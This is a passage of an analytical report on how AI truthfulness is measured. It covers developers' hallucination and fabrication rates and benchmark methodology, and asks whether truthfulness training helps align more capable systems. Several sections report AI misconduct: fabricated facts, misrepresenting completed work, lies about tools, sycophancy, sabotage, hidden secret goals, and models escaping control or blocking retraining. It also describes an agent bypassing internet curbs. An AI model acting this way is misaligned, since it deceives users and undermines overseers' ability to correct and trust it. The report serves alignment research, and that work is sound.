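The GPT-5.5 results show why error rates are needed both per claim and per response. On flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% most likely means that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%. In that case, the two results are consistent if GPT-5.5 made roughly a quarter more claims per response. For example, if GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong, about 40% of its responses contain an error, assuming errors are independent. If GPT-5.5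 makes 12.5 claims per response and gets 3.85% of them wrong, about 39% of its responses contain an error.

A user who reads one sentence of an answer is better off with GPT-5.5, but one who needs the whole answer to be right gains almost nothing. The extra claims may also be useful if they are relevant.

OpenAI gives its results for the next two models mostly in words and charts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and reproduced flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings that leave the model little time to reason.

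OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model, uses flagged conversations, a set resembling ordinary fact-heavy conversations, and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI states that none of the results reflect how common errors are in real use. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' claims, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on the difficult professional questions and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Like the ratios for GPT-6 Astra's false reports of its own work, these reductions do not give absolute rates.

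### Rates of fabrication and concealed doubt

OpenAI has continued to publish rates from real traffic for a narrower group of failures, in which a model misrepresents what it knows or has done. Two of the categories Williams and colleagues track are close to negligent falsehoods: fabricated facts, which graders found in about 322 of every 100,000 responses that GPT-5.4 wrote for ChatGPT users, and concealed uncertainty, which they found in 247. They also found 259 responses per 100,000 that misrepresented whether the work was complete and 207 that contained lies about tools.

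The first two categories together cover at most 0.57% of responses. A model that just met Hilton's limit and made seven unhedged claims per response would state a negligent falsehood in about 0.7% of responses, so GPT-5.4 appears at first to be within the target.

The comparison is too generous. For these categories the graders read the model's private reasoning, and Williams and colleagues say that detecting deception often depends on the reasoning revealing the model's intent. A model that misreads a web page and sincerely reports the wrong number may show no sign of deception in its reasoning, yet the error would be negligent if another system would have read the page correctly. These categories leave out many of GPT-5.2's errors. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty together appeared in at most 0.51% of its responses, while the December evaluation found a major factual error in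 5.8%.

The production rates are uncertain too. Before looking at the real data, Williams and colleagues forecast 127 responses with fabricated facts per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the graders found 322. Their registered plan also listed the GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 268, an error they later corrected. According to the later GPT-5.6 card, the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than other graders, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

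OpenAI reports a higher estimate in the GPT-5.2 system card, where the model was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The categories that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, excluding one about whether the model notices a test, add up to less than 1% even if they never overlap. The two estimates come from different traffic and perhaps use different definitions. Since a developer's own figures for one model can differ this much, any single rate is probably best treated as an approximation.

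These rates are still useful for tracking concealed doubt, which the factual error rates don't measure. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts that Sol will conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's figures are harder to compare with OpenAI's. The system card results for Claude Mythos Preview that *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises come from test questions, such as those with a false premise. Failure rates on questions designed to mislead are almost useless for estimating the rate in everyday conversations, where few questions are misleading.

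In its card, Anthropic also uses "truthfulness" differently, to mean asserting only what the model believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. Anthropic measures factual hallucinations separately, and reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure.

Xu and colleagues' study of Google's AI Overviews provides a claim-level rate, between 4% and 11%, for a product that people use. It is an outside measurement on a large sample, so it is in some ways more informative than a developer's own tests. But the searches covered trending topics, on which reliable pages may be scarce, and the researchers checked the claims only against the cited pages.

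Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2%, like the Claude results, comes from test questions. None of these numbers supports ranking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by how truthful their assistants are in use.

### Published figures and the 99.9% target

The published figure closest to Hilton's target is for GPT-5.2, which reportedly made factual errors in 0.8% of its claims, eight times his limit of 0.1%. This figure counts all factual errors, including any that an AI system could not have avoided, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention excluding hedged claims. If the 0.8% were exactly right, GPT-5.2 would meet the target only if at most about one in eight of its errors were both negligent and unhedged. This seems unlikely for a model with a search tool, since a more careful search could probably have prevented many of its errors.

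The grader's mistakes make even this conclusion uncertain. Suppose it catches 80% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 0.7% of true claims. A model that got exactly 0.1% of its claims wrong would then receive a score of

0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.007 = 0.0078

or 0.8%. If the grader never flagged a true claim, the same score would mean a true rate of 1%. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to tell these cases apart, so GPT-5.2 might have been close to the target or ten times over it. The response-level rate of 5.8% makes the better case less likely. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 0.7% of responses with seven claims would contain any error, so most of the flagged responses would have to be false alarms.

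GPT-5.2 is also a year old. Its successors made fewer errors on flagged conversations, and a model that made one-eighth as many errors as GPT-5.2 would reach 0.1%. OpenAI's comparisons don't show whether GPT-6 Astra has reached that rate, because the cards give no ordinary-use error rate for the model at either end of the comparisons.

OpenAI already does most of what a direct measurement requires. It samples real conversations, extracts claims and checks them with a grader that searches the web. It would still have to separate hedged claims from unhedged ones, have people review the claims flagged as false, and judge which confirmed falsehoods were negligent. The human work would be modest. The postgraduates who checked claims for Fan and colleagues took roughly five minutes per claim, so one reviewer could check the 689 flagged claims in the example audit in about 57 hours.

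## Checking that the model is still useful and competitive

OpenAI's published comparisons mostly compare a model's errors with its predecessor's. Hilton's competitiveness condition requires comparing a model with the best systems available in the same month, on what it can do as well as what it gets wrong. A developer who trains a model to be more truthful therefore has to test it against those systems on the same tasks, with the same tools and at a similar cost.

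### Making the comparison fair

Scores from different months may not be comparable, even for the same model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points, at $3.26 per task. By late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced or upgraded more than half of the tests, and the same model scored 57 points, at $6.25 per task. The best rival also changes quickly. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a Google slide gave Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Gemini 4 Neon 61. Neon came out three weeks after Carbon, at three-quarters of the price per token.

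Testers have to decide how to score tasks that a model refuses. When a request triggers the safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable models, it goes to an older Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened to Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the index's tasks. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, while Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

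Leaving out tasks that a model refused can inflate its score. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had gone to an older model. If a model averages 50% on 113 tasks and would score zero on the other nine, it averages 46% on all 122. A truthful model that declines hard tasks gains the same advantage if testers leave those tasks out.

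Many ways of reducing falsehoods use more computation, which can raise a model's score on its own. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 at five effort settings, the model scored 58 points at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest, which used 11 times as many output tokens. For a fair comparison, a system that answers every question twice to check for consistency should therefore be compared with a rival given twice its usual computation.

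The current leader has the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points at its maximum setting, where each task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz's November post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* puts it at about 62 one setting lower, level with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Indices, preferences and tests of real work

A general index shows whether training has damaged a model's abilities. The current version of the Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It also rewards truthfulness a little, since Artificial Analysis derives 5% of the total from how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A developer who compares the index with a hallucination rate h, in percent, should take this part out first, or the same quality counts twice:

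index without it = (index − 0.05 × (100 − h)) / 0.95

This gives 58.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has 60 points and a rate of 11%, and 59.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, which has 59 points and a rate of 50%. Carbon goes from one point ahead to one point behind, so its lead came from giving fewer wrong answers. The published scores are rounded, so both gaps are too small to matter much.

An index measures performance on tasks with clear instructions and misses much of what makes an assistant pleasant or easy to use. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index, yet Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on it was negative. He found it good at extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly, which would inflate its scores on tests that use them.

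Blind preference tests cover some of this. A judge sees two answers without knowing which model wrote them and picks the better one, and testers turn the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. These follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so a model that leads by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,318 points and Fable 5.2 scored 1,271 in a test where people judge interactive 3D scenes. The 47-point lead means people would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time.

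A small test can easily miss a real loss, so "no significant difference" does not prove that two models are equally good, though developers often treat it as proof. With 50 comparisons, a test will usually fail to detect that judges choose the truthful model only 40% of the time. A developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. It takes about 620 comparisons to rule out a preference below 45% with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of succeeding if the models are equal.

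Preference tests reward accuracy only when raters notice errors, and raters under time pressure miss many of them. Tests of real work can check more closely, but they vary in how they treat false claims. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal assignments, compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The score therefore reflects both usefulness and truthfulness. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2.

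AA-Briefcase, which has the largest weight of the index's knowledge-work tests, is more lenient. Its AI grader sees the submitted work but not the cited sources. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a submission because it can't confirm what a source contains. A model that invents a plausible reference can therefore pass a criterion that a more truthful model fails by admitting it has no source.

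Which model ranks first also depends on the tasks tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but rate it poorly for software engineering. Fable 5.2 leads the general index. Before seeing the scores, a developer should choose tasks that resemble what the assistant's users do.

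### Comparing answers of different length

Many tests unfairly favor long answers, because checklists give points for everything an answer includes and raters may mistake length for thoroughness. A truthful model that has learned to leave out doubtful claims will write less and can lose points for it, even where the missing text was worthless.

HealthBench Professional corrects for this. It has 525 conversations about medical questions, and physicians wrote the criteria for each, which are worth between −10 and +10 points. The score then loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

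adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Suppose one model writes 4,500 characters and has a raw score of 60, while another writes 2,500 and has a raw score of 57. The deductions are 7.35 and 1.47, so the model with the shorter answer has the higher adjusted score, 55.5 against 52.7. Adding 500 characters, or about 80 words, improves the adjusted score only if it raises the raw score by more than 1.47 points. OpenAI reports HealthBench scores in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and anyone comparing them with older results needs to check that both sets include the deduction.

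The deduction depends only on length, so a useful warning about side effects lowers the score as much as equally long padding. An invented statistic also lowers the score no more than a true one of the same length, unless it violates one of the physicians' criteria.

Preference tests need a different correction. Suppose judges prefer the wordier model's answers 60% of the time, but would choose the longer of two equally good answers of these lengths 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, effects on preference add as log-odds. The observed result is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and the effect of length is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a preference of about 55%, so about half of the apparent advantage came from length.

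Shorter answers can still be less useful. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that this was because it was more likely to omit key facts. A falsehood rate would not reflect these omissions, since it counts only false statements.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced at Artificial Analysis, separates what a model knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models answer from memory, without tools. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the two main measures:

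- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all answers that are not correct

The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and on the other 6 it declined or was partly right.

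xAI's Grok 4.20, from March, was at the other end. Its early version had a hallucination rate of 22%, a record at the time, so whatever its accuracy, it answered at most 22 questions in 100 wrongly. But it scored only 48 points on the general index of the day, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports. It was more truthful than its rivals on this test without being competitive with them.

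A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose GPT-5.5 flipped a coin before each answer and said "I don't know" on tails. Out of 100 questions, it would then answer about 28.5 correctly and 18.5 wrongly, and decline to answer 53. Its hallucination rate would fall from 86% to 26%, close to Grok's, even though it was no better at choosing which questions to answer. Its net score would fall from 20 to 10.

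The rate can also get worse when a model improves. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it makes no additional errors, but its rate rises to 67% because the 20 errors are divided by 30 questions not answered correctly instead of 40. The share of all questions answered wrongly avoids both problems if it is reported with the share answered correctly.

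Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions in October and removed many that had become too easy, so newer results are not comparable with those above. The table shows four leading models on the new version, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's own page. Where only the net score and the hallucination rate h were available, accuracy is calculated as (net + h) / (1 + h).

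| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Voss reported a 4.2% hallucination rate for Carbon, which does not match the 11% here. The 4.2% figure is close to both Carbon's share of wrong answers among all questions and Argon's rate, so it probably uses a different denominator or belongs to Argon.

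Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer models, rank first and second on accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Because GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate than Opus 5.5, it gets at least about two-thirds of the questions right and at most about 20 in 100 wrong. That upper limit is four times Carbon's rate of wrong answers.

### Better or only quieter

A graph of right answers (vertical axis) against wrong answers (horizontal axis) per 100 questions can show whether a method has improved a model. A model that declines every question sits at the bottom left corner. If a model declines questions at random, it moves towards that corner in a straight line, because it loses the same share of its right and wrong answers. If it declines the questions it is least sure of, it loses a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones and follows a curve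 above that line.

A new method has to be compared with the original model's whole curve, not only with its usual position on it. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong, and a simple filter on its confidence changes this to 50 right and 15 wrong. Training the model to be truthful then gives 48 right and 15 wrong. This halves the errors, but so does the filter, which keeps two more right answers, so the training has only made the model answer fewer questions. With 57 right and 15 wrong, the trained model would have improved on the filter.

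For long answers, the same graph should show relevant true claims and false claims per response on its axes. For example, Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward changed the average answer from about 20 true claims and 2.3 false ones to 14 true and 0.4 false. Deleting claims at random until 14 true ones remained would have left 1.6 false ones, so the training did much better than random deletion. This comparison doesn't show that the training did better than deleting the claims the model was least sure of.

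No model in the table beats another on both measures, so the four form a trade-off curve of their own. Carbon gets about 10 more questions right than Argon and 2 or 3 more wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 10 more right than Carbon but about 17 more wrong. To find out whether Fable 5.1 is worse at judging when it is right or just more willing to guess, a tester could ask it to answer only when it is at least 90% sure and compare its results with the other models'.

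### Whether truthfulness costs usefulness

For a model with fixed knowledge, fewer wrong answers usually mean fewer right ones. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check removed both, and developers have often moved their models toward more of both. Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 on the older version of AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the extra guesses were right about half the time.

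The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar change, in which Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain. Its net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. A developer who looked only at accuracy or the net score would have approved the change.

Users can also reward a less truthful model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic and began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

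The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The episode is good evidence that people prefer agreement in the moment, so a truthful model may lose short preference tests to a flattering one. It is weaker evidence that this preference lasts, since many users complained once they recognised the flattery. Preference tests should therefore include cases where the user is wrong, and developers should measure whether people keep using an assistant for weeks.

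Over longer periods, usefulness and truthfulness have improved together. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model took first place on the general index while its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Argon then scored 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the index, and Artificial Analysis attributed the gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

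Some of this is the double counting described above, since a lower hallucination rate directly raises the index score. But non-hallucination has a weight of only 5% in the current version. At that weight, even a 38-point fall in the rate would add about two points, so most of Argon's gain must have come from elsewhere. A lower rate on one test may also not carry over to other tests. In The Decoder's fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

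The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Improving a model's knowledge and its judgment of the limits of that knowledge raises its whole curve, but at any given time the developer still chooses a point on that curve. The most useful point depends on the ratio of the harm a wrong answer does to the user to the good a right answer does. On the numbers in the table, Fable 5.1 is the best of the four models if that ratio is below about 0.6, Carbon is best between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon is best above about 4.

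A confidence target of 99.9% sets a much larger penalty for a wrong answer, 999 times the value of a right one, and all four models would score better on these questions by answering none of them. Even Argon, which declines about half of the questions, is right on only about 96% of those it answers. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask, and the models had to answer them from memory.

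## Whether this work helps align more capable systems

A truthful assistant is useful in itself, but Hilton proposed the project mainly as practice for aligning AGI, which means making it act as people intend. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* sets three requirements for a "warm-up" goal: it must be plausibly achievable within a few years, lead to projects that help with AGI, and resemble aligned AGI in structure.

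### The warm-up argument

Safety researchers often choose a project to test one method, as Redwood Research did when it used stories without injuries to study adversarial training. Hilton wanted some of them to choose an ambitious goal instead and use whatever methods help achieve it. Successive projects can then build on each other, and researchers can see more easily whether the whole approach works. If the goal resembles aligned AGI, even projects that nobody planned at the start are likely to be useful. But researchers get less direct feedback on each method and may lose sight of AGI.

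Rare failures matter for both truthful language models and AGI. Hilton's target allows one negligent falsehood per thousand claims, but even one sufficiently bad failure by an AGI could be too many. At that rate, a system that made a million important decisions would fail a thousand times, so the target is only a first step towards the reliability AGI needs.

Simple human supervision also fails in both cases. Hilton did not expect training on human judgments to be enough for AGI. Later experiments in which training made wrong answers more convincing to raters have strengthened this part of the argument. Truthfulness gives researchers a reason to develop critiques and debate now, while they can still find the right answers and check whether the methods work.

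A truthful assistant and an aligned AGI also both have to be competitive, since people could choose a more capable rival instead.

Hilton chose negligent falsehoods because, unlike falsehoods in general, they are clear failures of alignment. Hilton also mentions a much bolder argument from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center. As Hilton summarises it, eliminating negligent falsehoods would in some sense be enough to align AGI in general, through "indirect normativity", which means specifying a procedure for finding out what people would want instead of writing down the right values. Roughly, people could ask a perfectly truthful system whether they would approve of a plan if they understood all its consequences, and reject the plan if the answer was no.

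That argument requires truthful answers to questions no person can check, from a system that may know far more than its judges. A model could meet Hilton's target for ordinary conversations and still be useless for this purpose.

### Hilton's five conditions at the end of 2026

Hilton thought the work would be most valuable under five conditions:

- Transformative AI, which changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is 10 to 40 years away. Counted from January 2022, that means 2032 to 2062. The early end now looks more likely than the late one, and may itself be too late. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director suspects that the changes between today's AI and broadly superhuman AI will be no larger than those of the past ten years.
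- Developers build it with techniques that resemble modern deep learning. This looks right so far, since the leading models are still large neural networks trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. ARC's director described roughly this design in 2016.
- Takeoff is slow, meaning that abilities improve without a sudden jump and researchers can spot dangerous behaviour early. Progress has been fast, but there have been warnings. In 2022 Hilton had seen no clear signs of language models seeking power or deliberately deceiving people to win approval. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of several developers' leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.
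- Alignment does not require vastly more theoretical insight. This is still uncertain. ARC's director puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and thinks developers could also fail by applying workable methods badly.
- The current picture of the risks is incomplete. Hilton later explained this as the view that much of the existential risk comes from something other than AI seeking power, such as persuasion, social upheaval or deliberate misuse. It remains plausible but is hard to check. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a mild example of harm that involved no attempt to gain power.

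The shorter timeline weakens the case most, because Hilton described the project as a long-term investment. Even with a slow takeoff, the work may not help align more capable systems. A commenter on Hilton's post pointed out that methods for making weak systems truthful could stop working on smarter ones, just as the methods that make small children believe in Santa Claus stop working as the children grow up.

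### Whether the work would happen anyway

Companies profit from accurate assistants, so they might do this research without help from people concerned about AGI. Hilton called this a valid concern but thought the project was distinctive enough to be worthwhile. A version of WebGPT aimed purely at capability would not have relied nearly as much on human feedback, and Hilton thought the focus on negligent falsehoods was unlikely to spread beyond the alignment community in the near future.

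Much of the work spread. RLHF became a standard stage in making chat models. OpenAI now publishes factual error rates, and Anthropic reports hallucination and honesty results in its system cards. Artificial Analysis ranks models partly by how rarely they give wrong answers.

Hilton's forecast was still right in a narrow sense, because no leading developer reports a rate of negligent falsehoods. The published rates also include errors that an AI system could not have avoided.

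The objection is therefore strong against further work on accuracy on ordinary questions, because customers notice those errors, so companies have a reason to fix them. It is weaker against work whose benefits customers rarely see, such as supervising answers that raters can't check or making models honest about their own aims.

A similar worry is that more truthful models attract investment in larger ones. Hilton did not consider this a major problem but recommended that researchers be particularly careful about what they publish and deploy.

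### Training models with web access

Some critics feared that research like WebGPT, which learned by acting on web pages, would encourage developers to let AI out of its "box", the closed environment that keeps it from affecting the world.

Hilton took the concern seriously but judged the case for it weak. As AI becomes more capable, it needs less access to the outside world to cause harm. Only very tight restrictions would make a real difference, and these would greatly hinder research. Hilton also argued that early experiments reveal risks while the stakes are low and help organisations learn to monitor their models. Researchers could still work on truthfulness with less web access if the danger turned out to be greater.

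The remaining argument is that there may be a period when AI can do serious damage but cannot yet escape a closed environment, and that habits formed earlier could make this period more dangerous. Hilton did not find this persuasive in 2022. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring led to a pause, as Hilton hoped it would, but containment matters more now than it did when WebGPT browsed for answers to Reddit questions.

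### Too little focus on the core problems

Another objection is that researchers who pursue a product-like goal will neglect the hardest parts of alignment. Hilton thought this "pretty reasonable" and suggested keeping some projects that test particular methods. The right number of these projects depends partly on how much of the danger comes from AI seeking power and how difficult alignment is. Anyone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from power-seeking should prefer methods designed for that threat. If simple methods might solve part of the problem, researchers should test them and find out what they fail to solve.

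*Returning to ARC* gives a more specific reason for concern. If developers penalise bad behaviour in training, the model may try harder to avoid the penalty while still pursuing reward. A powerful enough model might then escape human control so that it could cheat without being caught. If developers tried to retrain it, it would have a reason to stop them from noticing the problem. A model with ambitious long-term goals might look even better in tests, because it would behave in whatever way got it deployed.

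A grader gives the same reward to a model that always tells the truth and to one that does so only when it expects someone to check. A low falsehood rate is therefore weak evidence of what a system would say if it could get away with lying. Hilton answered this by treating truthfulness as one part of a portfolio, which is more convincing than treating it as a substitute for work on deception.

### Questions unlike those in training

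A commenter on Hilton's post raised a related problem. If language models answer mostly by interpolation, combining patterns from similar training examples, developers could get honest answers to an impressive share of questions without learning much about extrapolation, where a question differs from anything in training. The commenter thought nearly the whole alignment problem lay in extrapolation, and feared that people would see 98% honest answers and conclude that they had solved 98% of the problem.

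Hilton agreed that the value of the work could depend on avoiding such mistakes, and thought adversarial training would help. The commenter replied that finding difficult cases and adding them to the training data only extends the range of familiar questions. The commenter's example was a system that resists tricks by human teenagers but may not be much better prepared for a world with far more advanced technology. The commenter wanted researchers to design artificial problems that test other kinds of generalisation.

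Hilton's first numerical target does little to meet this objection. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a system's claims concerns its own aims, that all of these claims are negligent falsehoods, and that everything else it states is true. Its rate of negligent falsehoods would be 0.01%, a tenth of what the target allows. Testers could ask about its aims directly, but they would still need a way to find out that the answers were false.

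### Carry-over to honesty about the model's own conduct and aims

The warm-up would be most valuable if training models to answer truthfully also made them honest about themselves. Nobody appears to have built a model that meets Hilton's standard and then tested this, but several experiments are similar enough to be informative.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal in its system prompt, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When they asked directly about a secret goal, GPT-4.1 denied having one before the training and almost always confessed after it. The trained model falsely confessed in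 at most 1% of cases where it had no secret goal, and it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret goals about as successfully as before.

The researchers then repeated the training with very difficult questions that the model consistently answered wrongly. When its admissions matched the truth, it had to say that answers it believed were false, and most of the carry-over disappeared. When its admissions matched its mistaken beliefs instead, much of the carry-over returned.

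The project judges a model's statements by whether they are true. Correcting the model's sincere mistakes may teach it facts without making it more honest about itself. Training it not to state falsehoods it can recognise seems more likely to carry over to more capable systems, which is a reason to concentrate on negligent falsehoods. However, a falsehood also counts as negligent if the model could not recognise it but other AI systems would have.

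The secret goals in this experiment came from instructions, and goals that develop during training may be harder to reveal. The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it (61% of the time, down from 72%), so some confessions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty.

Wang and colleagues did test a goal instilled by training. Anthropic had trained a small Claude model to exploit flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. After general honesty fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its goals honestly 36% of the time. The same kind of training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings, including this one. The researchers were unsure how much the model knew about its hidden goal, so an honesty rate of 100% may not have been achievable.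 The fine-tuning data also included examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier lies, which are closer to the test than ordinary factual questions are.

Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both the successes and failures of earlier lie-detection studies hard to interpret.

The broadest positive evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. They compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training.

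The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests outside its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. These included MASK and other tests of deception and cheating. When the researchers rewarded the traits only in conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding deception in its private reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Training on the same kind of conversations with a general reward for helpfulness brought no significant improvement, so the reward mattered more than the topic.

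Some of the gain came with more refusals, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The model still did better on nearly all tests when the researchers excluded refusals. On 16 tests drawn from real use, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The biggest limitation for Hilton's argument is that the researchers trained truthfulness together with 14 other traits. Their results show that good conduct can carry over between subjects, but they don't show how much of the effect training truthfulness alone would have produced.

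The same study also suggests that truthfulness is a poor stand-in for overall alignment. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean that the tests always ranked the models in the same order. If alignment were a single property, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others.

Other attempts have generalized poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that behave well. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic conversations and tasks, it did not consistently differ from a model trained on documents about AI systems that behave badly.

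Lie detectors have a similar problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise several kinds of lie, then measured the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer, which is 50% for guessing. Training raised this chance from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie the detectors were trained on. On new kinds it stayed at 70–75%, barely better than asking an untrained model. The detectors seemed to learn the surface features of each kind of lie, so a model that learns not to invent citations might not learn to admit that it skipped a test.

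Greater accuracy alone doesn't make a model honest. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models know more facts but are not more honest under pressure. Direct honesty training can also have little effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that such training cut one model's deception rate only from 21% to 17–18%. For one version of the training, the estimated change ranged from a 20-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the improvement could be due to chance.

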